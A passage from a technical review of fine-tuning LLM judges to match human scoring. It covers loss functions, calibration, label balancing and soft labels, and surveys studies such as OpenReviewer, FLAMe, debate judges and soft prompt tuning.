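The first term on the right doesn't depend on the judge. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when pₖ = qₖ for every score. The loss is therefore smallest when the judge's probabilities equal the distribution of human scores for such answers.

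For example, suppose people give 35% of these answers a 2, 20% a 3 and 45% a 4. A judge that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.05 (using natural logarithms). A judge that puts 90% on 4 and 5% on each of 2 and 3 has an average loss of 1.70, although 4 is the most likely score for both judges.

Correcting an offset doesn't require any understanding of the answers. The simplest change training can make is to add a constant bₖ to the model's raw output for score k, whatever the answer. The slope of the average loss with respect to that constant is

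(average probability the judge gives to k) − (share of training labels equal to k)

If a judge gives too much probability to a score of 4, the slope for 4 is positive, and training lowers the output for 4 on every answer. When all the slopes reach zero, the judge's average score, computed from its probabilities, equals the human average. The offset should then also be close to zero on new answers of the same kind.

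People can learn a common level of strictness too. On one collection of English essays, Sunkavalli found that two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the untuned judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

Adding the same constant to every score can't separate a good answer from a bad one. To separate them, the model's activations must differ between the two answers, and the model must learn to use that difference during training. If the activations don't differ, the lowest loss comes from giving both answers the same probabilities. For example, a few thousand scored accounting answers can teach a judge how strict accountants are, but they can't teach it an exception to an accounting rule if none of them mention that exception.

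Fine-tuning may also teach a judge to reward features that merely correlate with quality. Huang and colleagues gave four tuned judges pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better, for example because it was more fluent or longer. The judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the test set, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The likeliest score and the average score

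Even a judge with the right probabilities can look inflated. With 35% on a 2, 20% on a 3 and 45% on a 4, the likeliest score is 4, but the average is

0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.1

If people's scores follow the same distribution, these are the expected results of reporting each possible score:

| Reported score | Mean error | Exact matches | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
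| 4 (likeliest) | +0.9 | 45% | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 3 (median) | −0.1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3.1 (average) | 0 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Using the most likely score gives the most exact matches but makes the result almost a point too high. If the probabilities for 2 and 4 were swapped, the result would be too low by the same amount. This method also hides differences between answers, because an answer with a 65% probability of a 4 and one with a 45% probability both get a 4.

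Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared averaging over a judge's score distribution with taking its most likely score. They tested three instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and one tuned judge, Prometheus-2-7B, on pairs of answers with a known preference. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

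Average scores were more accurate than likeliest scores mainly because the likeliest scores often tied. When GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 9 without writing a justification, its likeliest scores tied in 17% of pairs on one benchmark, and Llama's tied in 35%. In those tied pairs, the average scores favoured the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Where the likeliest scores didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. A finer scale didn't reliably reduce ties. With 99 possible scores instead of nine, GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied slightly more often.

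Averaging helps less if the judge writes a justification first. These are the results for Prometheus, the tuned judge, when it scored single answers:

| | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| With justification, likeliest score | 64.3% | 72.5% |
| With justification, average score | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| No justification, likeliest score | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| No justification, average score | 75.2% | 81.6% |

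Writing a justification before scoring commits the judge to one line of reasoning, and its probabilities then concentrate around the score that fits that reasoning. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the probabilities from GPT-4o and Llama were always less spread out after a justification. A judge can recover some of the lost spread by writing several justifications and averaging the resulting scores, but this takes more compute.

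Accuracy on pairs depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so these results show that averaging improves discrimination, but not whether it removes inflation.

Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct as a judge with the cross-entropy loss and compared two ways of reading its score. Across four test sets, the score the judge wrote had an average correlation of 0.52 with the reference scores. The average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, had an average correlation of 0.62. Part of this gap is sampling noise, because the written score was drawn at random from those probabilities and was not always the most likely one.

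Developers can also train the average directly. As *REAL* (2026) points out, cross-entropy treats all wrong scores alike. If a person gave a 1, probability on the 5 costs the judge as much as probability on the 2. With unlimited data this wouldn't matter, because the right distribution also has the right average. With limited data, it helps to add a term that depends on distance, where h is the human score:

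(Σ k pₖ − h)²

Adding this squared-error term raised the correlation in Chiang and colleagues' experiment from 0.62 to 0.65. The term can't replace cross-entropy if the probabilities themselves matter, because all distributions with the same average, such as 3.1, give the same squared error.

### How much compression is correct?

Suppose human scores have a variance of 1.5, of which 0.6 is noise, meaning differences between ratings of the same answer that nothing in the answer could predict. The other 0.9 comes from differences between answers:

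variance of human scores = variance between answers + average variance within an answer

1.5 = 0.9 + 0.6

The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average score people would give each answer. The best possible predictions therefore have a variance of 0.9, and their standard deviation is √(0.9/1.5), or 77%, of the standard deviation of human scores. A judge whose scores varied as much as human scores would have to exaggerate the differences between answers or add noise.

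If the judge can detect only some of the differences between answers, its scores should be even more compressed. If the differences it detects account for 0.5 of the 0.9 variance, its scores should have a variance of 0.5. Stretching them to the human range would make its errors larger. Fitting a line that predicts human scores from the judge's can show whether the judge's scores are too compressed. A slope of 1 means the spread is right for what the judge can detect, and a steeper slope means the scores are too close together.

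Rao and Callison-Burch fitted the line the other way round, predicting the judge's score from the human one, for essays by learners of English. When one human rater's score rose by a level, the other rater's rose by only 0.50 levels on average, which suggests that about half of the variance in a single rater's scores was noise. The judges were compared with labels that combined both raters' scores and so were less noisy. If the raters' errors were independent and equally large, a perfect judge would have had a slope of about 0.67. The five judges' slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, so noise explains only part of their compression.

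Sorting essays by their human score is a common way to check for compression, but it can mislead. The top group will include some essays that raters scored too high by mistake, so even a perfect judge will score that group lower than the humans did. Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting essays by one rater's score and comparing the judge with a second rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting.

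### When most of the labels are the same

In the training data for *SciEval*, 876 labels were 3s and 101 were 1s. A judge that learns this mix will seldom choose a 1, because a lesson has to fit a 1 about 8.7 times as well as it fits a 3 to make up for the difference in frequency. If the judge is unsure about a bad lesson, it will give it a 3.

Li, He and colleagues rebalanced the scores by cutting the number of 0s from 1,181 to 769 and using translation to create extra examples, which raised the 1s from 101 to 303 and the 2s from 585 to 748. If the number of 3s stayed the same, a lesson then has to fit a 1 only 2.9 times as well as a 3 for 1 to be the more likely score.

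But the judge's probabilities now match the new mix. On ordinary lessons, its odds of a 1 against a 3 will be about three times too high. Balancing the labels can therefore create a new offset. One remedy is to multiply each score's probability by its natural share divided by its share in the training data, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%. This makes the judge nearly as unlikely to give a 1 as it was before the labels were balanced, though it may still have learned more about bad lessons from the extra examples.

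*HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) shows the same trade-off outside judging, in small language models that predicted health ratings from sources such as wearable devices. Repeating rare labels in the training data made the models use more of the scale and improved a measure that counts every label equally, but slightly worsened overall accuracy and mean absolute error.

Developers can also give rare labels a larger weight in the loss without changing the data. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) notes that this is often impossible with proprietary models, whose owners let customers supply training data but not change the loss. Repeating the examples with rare labels has much the same effect.

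Labels from a model can also be skewed. In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a judge called Themis by tuning Qwen-2 "base" models, apparently the pretrained-only versions, on evaluations by GPT-4. About 56% of GPT-4's scores were 4s, and the tuned judge gave too many 4s. More balanced data reduced the problem.

A skew towards 4 isn't a fault if people give that many 4s to the answers the judge will see. Balancing makes most sense when rare scores matter most, such as when the judge has to catch bad answers, or when the training data has a different mix of scores from the answers the judge will grade.

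### Majority votes hide disagreement

When several people score the same answer, developers often keep only the most common score as the training label. Suppose seven of 20 people give an answer a 2, four give it a 3 and nine give it a 4. The average is 3.1, but the label is 4. If the same happens to every similar answer, the loss is smallest when the judge puts all its probability on 4. The average score weighted by the judge's probabilities is then also 4 rather than 3.1, because the training labels leave out the other scores.

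Using all 20 scores as separate training examples avoids this. So does using their shares as the target, which gives the same average loss.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, compared two ways of tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper calls these models pretrained but doesn't say whether they had instruction tuning. One version of each model learned from majority labels. The other learned mainly from the shares of raters who chose each label, with a smaller weight on the majority label to keep training stable. Because a few raters give only a rough estimate of the true shares, the researchers also shifted each target slightly in the direction that increased the loss most, to keep the judge from fitting the observed shares too closely.

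These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. A lower KL divergence means that the judge's probabilities are closer to the human shares, and accuracy is how often its likeliest label was also the most common human label:

| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
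| News summaries | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Training on shares improved the probabilities but barely changed which label had the highest probability. On the chat answers, too, correcting probabilities was much easier than improving discrimination. Before tuning, the KL divergence on these answers was 3.36 and accuracy was 62.0%. Training on majority labels alone removed most of the divergence but raised accuracy by only one point.

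### Training a judge to state a probability

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (October 2025) trained judges to state the share of people who would prefer answer B to answer A. They started from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and used about 50,000 labels in each of two ways.

The first was SFT on 5,000 pairs of answers with ten labels each. If seven of the ten labels favoured B, the target text contained 0.70. With only ten labels, the target has a standard error of 16 percentage points when the population is evenly divided.

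The second was reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. If y is 1 when the label favours B and 0 when it favours A, and p is the probability the judge wrote, the main version used

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

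and gave 0 for an output without a readable number. If a share p* of people prefer B, the expected reward is

1 − (p − p*)² − p*(1 − p*)

which is highest when p = p*. For instance, if 70% prefer B, writing 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, writing 0.5 earns 0.75, and writing 1 earns 0.70. A judge can therefore learn the share from single yes-or-no labels, without ever seeing the share itself. A second version used a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident mistakes more severely.

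The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. The researchers prompted it to judge as one of seven characters, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user. The main results therefore show how well a judge can learn a distribution of preferences, but not how well it learns the distribution of human preferences.

Li, Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 further pairs with ten labels each. "Squared error" compares the judge's probability for B with the share of labels favouring B. "Calibration error" groups verdicts by the judge's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. "Same verdict" is how often the judge preferred the same answer after the two answers swapped places.

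| Judge | Squared error | Calibration error | Agreement with majority | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untuned | 0.126 | 0.118 | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma, untuned, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Gemma, SFT | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, untuned | 0.182 | 0.185 | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen, untuned, rescaled | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% | 64.9% |
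| Qwen, SFT | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% | 90.1% |

The rescaled judges weren't fine-tuned. The researchers used temperature scaling, which adjusts how extreme the judges' probabilities for "A" and "B" are with a single number. The reinforcement learning rows are for the squared reward, which did better than the logarithmic one on every measure here.

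The table doesn't support the paper's claim that its methods beat the alternatives on all measures. For Gemma, rescaling gave a lower calibration error than any tuned version and a lower squared error than SFT. Tuning more clearly improved agreement and resistance to answer order.

The calibration error is also a poor test of this method, because the researchers computed it against the majority label. Suppose 70% of people prefer B in every pair. The ideal judge would write 0.7 each time and always agree with the majority, so its calibration error would be 0.3, while a judge that always wrote 1 would have an error of zero. Squared error against the share of people who preferred each answer is a fairer measure, and by that measure reinforcement learning did best for both models. Some of the remaining error, at most 0.025, comes from having only ten labels per pair.

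A judge should give an answer the same probability of being better whichever order the two answers appear in, so the researchers also measured how much that probability changed when the order was swapped. For Qwen, the average change fell from 0.35 to 0.18 with SFT and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. For Gemma, it fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with SFT and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. The training data included every pair in both orders, with the labels adjusted to match, which probably explains much of the improvement. Adding written reasoning to SFT reduced Qwen's average change to 0.17 but raised Gemma's to 0.23, slightly worse than before tuning.

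Li, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on many single labels makes better use of a labelling budget than SFT on fewer pairs with ten labels each. The variety of the data seems to matter most, since Qwen did worse after reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each than on the 50,000 single labels. They didn't try SFT on the 50,000 single labels, with "A" or "B" as the target. Cross-entropy would also push that judge's token probabilities towards the true shares, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

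Individual probabilities could still be far off. In one example, a user wanted to know how to get rid of a rash on the neck. Answer A listed creams and home remedies, while answer B just advised seeing an allergist, and the ten labels were evenly split. Qwen gave B a probability of 0.15 before tuning, 0.90 after SFT with written reasoning, 0.75 after reinforcement learning with the squared reward, and 0 with the logarithmic reward.

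The researchers also tested the judges on human labels, and the best tuned version agreed with the majority of three experts more often than GPT-4 did. But a majority vote can't show whether 70% of people would agree when a judge gives a score of 70%. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, human voters preferred an older Gemma model to a newer one 43.4% of the time, and the closest tuned judge predicted 36.6%. This comparison uses only the average over all the prompts, so errors on individual pairs could have cancelled out.

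## How much closer to human judgement does fine-tuning bring a judge?

Fine-tuning usually brings a judge's average score close to the human average, and it can give the judge a human-like spread of scores. Its effect on the judge's ability to tell better answers from worse ones varies much more, from almost nothing to a large improvement. Some of the best-known results are hard to interpret because of how they treat ties, or because they compare the tuned judge with other companies' models instead of with the same model before tuning.

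### An early experiment with 1,630 examples

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early before-and-after comparison, using two judges made from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained-only model. The untuned judge was trained only to follow instructions, using 3,200 good replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. The tuned judge was also trained on 1,630 examples of judging.

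Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no human scores out of five. The researchers therefore had the untuned judge write justifications and scores, and kept those that put the answers in the same order as people did. They also dropped some of the examples with a score of 4, because 4 was by far the most common score. Since the scores came from the untuned judge and were only checked against human rankings, a judge can learn from this data which answer is better, but not how strictly people would score it.

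These results are from 541 held-out examples. Kendall's correlation, in its simplest form, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 |
| Questions with every answer in the right order | 10.1% | 13.1% |
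| Perfect scores that went to people's top answer | 39.6% | 41.5% |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 13.6 points, while both correlations hardly moved. Ties probably explain why, although the paper doesn't specify how ties were counted. Without ties, an accuracy of 78.7% would give a Kendall correlation of 0.787 − 0.213 = 0.57, more than twice the reported figure. Counting ties as errors would make the mismatch worse, because fewer than 21.3% of pairs would be in the wrong order.

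Counting ties as correct doesn't fit the figures either. With a different scoring prompt, the untuned judge had an accuracy of 26.6% and a Kendall correlation of −0.16. If ties had counted as correct, the other 73.4% of pairs would all have been in the wrong order, and the correlation would have been −0.47 or lower.

The figures fit best if the researchers left tied pairs out when they calculated accuracy. Ties must have been common, because the tuned judge ranked all of a question's answers correctly only 13.1% of the time. Random rankings without ties would have been right at least 21% of the time, since questions had 2.85 answers on average.

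If ties count as half, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's correlation. That gives about 62% before tuning and 63% after. This estimate is rough because the paper may average its correlations over questions and its accuracy over pairs, but it suggests the 13.6-point rise greatly overstates the improvement.

Tuning also helped the judge produce more usable pairs of answers with different scores. When each judge scored new answers written by its own model, the tuned judge produced 3,964 such pairs, and the untuned judge produced 541 from the same number of prompts. The untuned judge mostly gave scores of 4 and didn't always follow the required format.

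The perfect scores are the closest thing here to a test for inflation. Both before and after tuning, the judge's 5s picked out people's favourite answer only slightly more often than the 35% (1 in 2.85) expected by chance. Nearly six in ten 5s still went to an answer that people had ranked below another one. Some of those 5s may have been fair, because two answers to the same question can both deserve the top score. The percentage also doesn't depend on how many 5s the judge gave, so tuning could have halved their number without changing it. A 5 was therefore a weak sign of which answer was best, but this result can't establish whether the judge's scores were too high.

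### Conference reviews with the right average

With 79,000 human reviews to learn from, a judge can match the human average almost exactly. Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to review machine learning papers and rate them. The reviews came from ICLR and NeurIPS since 2022, and the researchers kept only those whose authors had said they were confident. They tested the judge on 400 other papers from the two latest conferences, with all ratings converted to a scale from 1 to 10. "Error" is the distance from the average rating that reviewers gave the paper:

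| Reviewer | Average rating | Standard deviation | Average error | Matched at least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untuned | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2.95 | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untuned | 6.9 | 2.8 | 3.03 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untuned | 7.6 | 1.7 | 2.77 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 7.7 | 0.8 | 2.34 | 23.8% |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 55.5% |
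| Humans | 5.4 | 1.2 | | |

Fine-tuning removed an offset of 2.7 points, but a judge can do that without telling good papers from bad ones. If the papers' average human ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2, a judge that gave every paper a 5.4 would also have an average error of about 0.96. A judge that sticks to common ratings can also match at least one of several reviewers fairly easily.

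The published figures allow a rough estimate of discrimination. OpenReviewer's errors average 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.85, so the mean squared error is 0.96² + 0.85² = 1.64. With no offset and a correlation of r between the judge and the human averages,

1.64 = 1.1² + 1.2² − 2r × 1.1 × 1.2

which gives an r of about 0.38. It would be lower if the 1.2 describes single ratings, because averages vary less. OpenReviewer therefore seems to separate papers to some extent. But the same calculation for the untuned Llama gives anything from about zero to 0.4, depending on how the published figures were rounded, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning improved its discrimination at all.

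Idahl and Ahmadi also had GPT-4o decide which of two generated reviews was closer to the human ones. It chose OpenReviewer's review over its own 60% of the time. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is an untuned judge of the kind OpenReviewer was meant to improve on.

*RottenReviews*, presented by Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues at the CIKM conference in 2025, seems to point the other way. In it, judges scored the quality of peer reviews, not papers. Graduate students had scored 753 reviews of 200 submissions from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an untuned judge, had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with the students' scores. A fine-tuned Llama-3 8B did somewhat better, but two simple statistical models, a random forest and a linear regression, did better still, at over 0.45. Their inputs were features such as a review's length, politeness and number of questions.

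Length alone had a correlation of 0.51 with the students' scores across all the reviews. The other figures are averages over five test groups, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that counting words would have done about as well as any of the judges.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small. With five test groups, each version of the tuned judge learned from only about 600 reviews, less than a hundredth of OpenReviewer's data. It may also matter that the students saw all the reviews of a paper together, while the untuned judges saw them one at a time, and that the students had only the paper's title and abstract. Without the full paper, they often couldn't check whether a criticism was right, so a long, detailed review would have looked good to them even if its criticisms were wrong.

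The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. OpenReviewer's best results concern the average score, which Kendall's correlation ignores. For bell-shaped data, a Kendall correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.56. Even the untuned GPT-4o in *RottenReviews* may therefore have ordered reviews better than the fine-tuned OpenReviewer ordered papers, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

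### A human spread without human agreement

A judge can learn to use the whole scale without learning which answers deserve which scores. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found this in models that scored answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They fine-tuned three open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on human scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. None of the training questions were in the 405 test items. The paper calls the models "base" before this training.

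These are averages over the three models. Preference training, the last step, teaches a model to favour good outputs over bad ones.

| Judge | Spread, relative to human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.32 | 0.081 |
| Untuned, with scored examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.122 |
| SFT | 1.07 | 0.129 |
| SFT, then preference training | 1.08 | 0.132 |

SFT more than tripled the spread and removed the compression entirely, but the correlation stayed very low.

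The wider spread probably made the scores less accurate. If s is the judge's spread relative to the human one and r is the correlation, then the mean squared error, leaving out any offset, is

1 + s² − 2rs

times the variance of the human scores. Using the averages in the table, that is 1.05 for the untuned judges and 1.88 after SFT. A judge that gave every answer the human average would get exactly 1. With a correlation of 0.129, the smallest error comes from a spread of only 13% of the human one. A chart in which the judge's scores are distributed like the human scores is therefore weak evidence of a good judge.

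Noisy human scores may explain some of the low correlation. The researchers had only one combined set of human scores for the health questions, so they couldn't measure how well people agreed with one another. For a second set of questions, about daily life, three people scored each answer. Two people's scores correlated at about 0.36 on two subjective qualities, while untuned judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.21 and 0.24. If people agree about as well on health answers, even the tuned judges agree with people far less than people agree with one another.

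### A judge that agreed too readily

Some untuned judges tend to agree with whoever is making an argument. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) measured this using questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. In a debate, two models argued for different answers and quoted from the story. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

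The consultant's answer is correct half the time, so a perfect judge would accept it 50% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, which was instruction-tuned but not fine-tuned as a judge, accepted it 72% of the time. It therefore accepted at least 22 wrong answers in every 100 cases, which limits its accuracy to 78%.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies that people had judged. Each label recorded the person's verdict and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. About one verdict in ten may have been wrong.

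After tuning, the judge sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, going from 22 points too trusting to 14 points too sceptical. The paper suggests this happened because the consultants in the training data were people or GPT-4-Turbo, while the test consultant was a much smaller Llama 3 model, which may have argued less well or just differently. When the researchers trained this consultant to be more persuasive, the judge sided with it about half the time. The judge had learned from the human labels how far to trust the consultants in its training data, and that level of trust didn't suit the original Llama 3 consultant.

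On 433 test questions, the tuned judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 68% with a single consultant. The 68% means it accepted correct answers only 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Arnesen and colleagues also had it assess two consultants separately, one for each answer, and averaged the results. Averaging cancels any general tendency to agree or disagree, and accuracy rose to 72%. Any such tendency left after tuning therefore lowered the judge's accuracy with a single consultant by at most about four points, and most of its remaining mistakes had other causes.

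Tuning also improved probability calibration. The untuned judge was overconfident when it wrote down a probability, and the token probabilities it gave to the two debaters' names were mostly close to 0 or 1. After tuning, those token probabilities were more moderate and matched the judge's accuracy better. They were also better calibrated than the judge's written confidence figures, even though it had been trained to write such figures. The paper calls the final calibration "near-ideal", but it shows both the calibration and the gain in accuracy over the untuned judge only in chart form.

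### Does it help to show a judge bad judgements?

SFT shows a judge only the judgements it should imitate, and with enough human labels it can produce a strong judge. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) collected 5.3 million human judgements on 102 tasks from earlier research and fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on them with SFT. They spent three to four hours on each dataset and checked with its creators where the instructions were unclear.

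The result, FLAMe, chose the better answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known preference. GPT-4 scored 85.9% and GPT-4o 84.7%. FLAMe was also less affected than the untuned judges by the order of the answers, their length and irrelevant text in the prompt. These comparisons are with other companies' models, so they don't show how much of FLAMe's ability came from tuning.

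A small amount of well-chosen data helped about as much as a large amount of mixed data. Another 50 training steps on four sets of human preferences raised FLAMe's accuracy on RewardBench to 87.8%. A version trained from the start on a mixture of tasks chosen to suit that benchmark reached 87.0% with about a twenty-fifth of the training examples. Part of that gain may come from fitting the benchmark rather than from judging better in general.

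*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested the same model before tuning, after SFT, and after SFT combined with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one good and one bad. Most of these outputs were judgements. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements for each question, and those with the right verdict counted as good and the others as bad. The right verdicts came partly from people and partly from other models.

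If P is the probability that the judge now gives to a judgement and P₀ is the probability it gave before training, the usual DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log(P(good)/P₀(good)) − log(P(bad)/P₀(bad))])

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, and β sets how closely the judge must stay to the original model. The loss falls when the good judgement gains more probability than the bad one, relative to where each started. SFT, by contrast, can raise the probability of a good judgement while a similar bad one becomes more likely too.

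The researchers made 680,000 such pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, among other models. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks with pairs of answers, two with yes-or-no verdicts and four with scores:

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

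SFT alone produced most of the improvement in scoring but only about a fifth of the improvement on pairs. Long justifications may be part of the reason, since they made up 70% of the training pairs and only a few words in each determine the verdict. When the researchers removed the examples with a verdict but no justification, accuracy on pairs fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even with DPO.

The scoring results are weaker evidence of agreement with people, because GPT-4 supplied four of the six sets of reference scores. On the two sets scored by people, the fully trained 8B judge had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52, while untuned GPT-4o had 0.65 and 0.69. On one of the sets scored by GPT-4, the 8B judge reached 0.92 and GPT-4o 0.82, so the tuned judge had apparently learned GPT-4's standards better than people's.

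Preference training doesn't always add much. In the study of Indian-language health answers, adding it after SFT raised the correlation by only 0.003. The two experiments differ in their data, languages and models, so it's unclear why DPO helped much more in one than in the other.

### Training 32 vectors instead of the whole model

A judge can come much closer to human scores even when its weights stay the same. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) showed this with soft prompt tuning in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that are placed in front of the others and don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these extra vectors, using the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary SFT.

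The researchers trained 32 extra vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers without changing the model's own 8 billion parameters. The other judges were Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, 0.8B and 9B. The names don't show whether these were instruction-tuned versions.

The data came from FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three people scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. On all three scales 5 was the best score, so a completely polite reply got a 5 for toxicity. The training target for each quality was the average of the three people's scores, rounded to a whole number. The training set had 9,615 replies and the test set had 1,941. Each judge had a separate soft prompt for each quality.

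With a short rubric, several untuned judges agreed with people less than chance would predict. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for scores assigned at random in the right proportions, and negative for systematic disagreement. For Qwen 0.8B, alpha was −0.76 on bias and −0.75 on toxicity. The Qwen judges underrated answers on both, giving mostly 1s and 2s, while people's bias scores centred on 3 and their toxicity scores were mostly 4s and 5s.

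Llama 8B had an alpha of −0.54 on toxicity, partly because it used the scale backwards. Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39. The mistake is easy to make because the judge has to rate "toxicity" but give the highest number to the least toxic reply. The paper attributes Qwen's low scores to its reliance on a few numbers, but a judge that gives nearly every polite reply a 1 may have used the scale backwards too.

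The longer guideline written for the human raters states that 1 is the worst score and 5 the best. Giving it to untuned judges raised alpha on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 8B. On bias and personalization, it helped some judges and hurt others.

Soft prompts improved agreement for all four judges on all three qualities. For Qwen 0.8B, alpha rose to 0.75 on bias and 0.74 on toxicity. Across all the judges and qualities, the mean absolute error fell from 0.89–2.64 points before tuning to 0.35–0.82 afterwards. In most cases, over 94% of the tuned judge's scores were within a point of the human score.

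A judge couldn't reach these alphas by copying the human average, because an alpha well above zero requires agreement with people about individual replies. This makes the study better evidence of improved discrimination than OpenReviewer's matching averages. But the largest gains partly come from correcting a misread scale, so it is fairer to compare the tuned judges with untuned ones that had the full guideline. The tuned judges still did better, though by much less. On toxicity, Llama 8B's alpha rose from 0.64 with the guideline to an average of 0.75 with soft prompts.

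Tuned Qwen 9B agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities, while tuned Llama 1B did worse than both. The GPT models were at a disadvantage because they had only the short rubric and no training on the human scores. The researchers tried two ways of setting the vectors' starting values and reported whichever did better on the test data, which makes the tuned judges look slightly better than they are.

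**What the vectors contributed.** Janusko and colleagues added random, untrained vectors to test whether merely disturbing a judge would stop it repeating the same score. This sometimes helped the worst judges, but the effect varied greatly between random sets, and trained vectors did better in nearly every case. The exception was Llama 1B on bias, where trained vectors gave very unstable results if they had started from random values. Qwen 9B was much steadier, and its alpha varied little across training runs with different random seeds.

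They also trained soft prompts with no written rubric. Qwen 9B did slightly better this way, by 0.03 to 0.08, so it could learn what to score and how from just 32 vectors. Llama 8B did worse on every quality, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. In this test the researchers read each score from the probabilities of the five digits instead of having the judge write it, which may explain Qwen's small gain.

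Finally, the researchers tested the toxicity judges on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset with no customer-chatbot conversations. Three of the four untuned judges had negative alphas. All four improved after tuning on the shopping conversations, and the best results were 0.62 for Qwen 9B and 0.41 for Llama 8B. Some of the improvement may just come from learning which way the scale runs, since these tests used the same short rubric that Llama 8B had misread.

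## Is the ability already in the untuned model, and can a cheaper correction bring it out?

An untuned model already has part of the ability to judge answers. Its justifications and its reactions to changed instructions can contain information about an answer's quality that its score leaves out, and researchers have recovered some of it without retraining the model. But corrections that take little compute mostly move the model's average score toward the human average. They improve the ranking of answers less reliably, and some make it worse.

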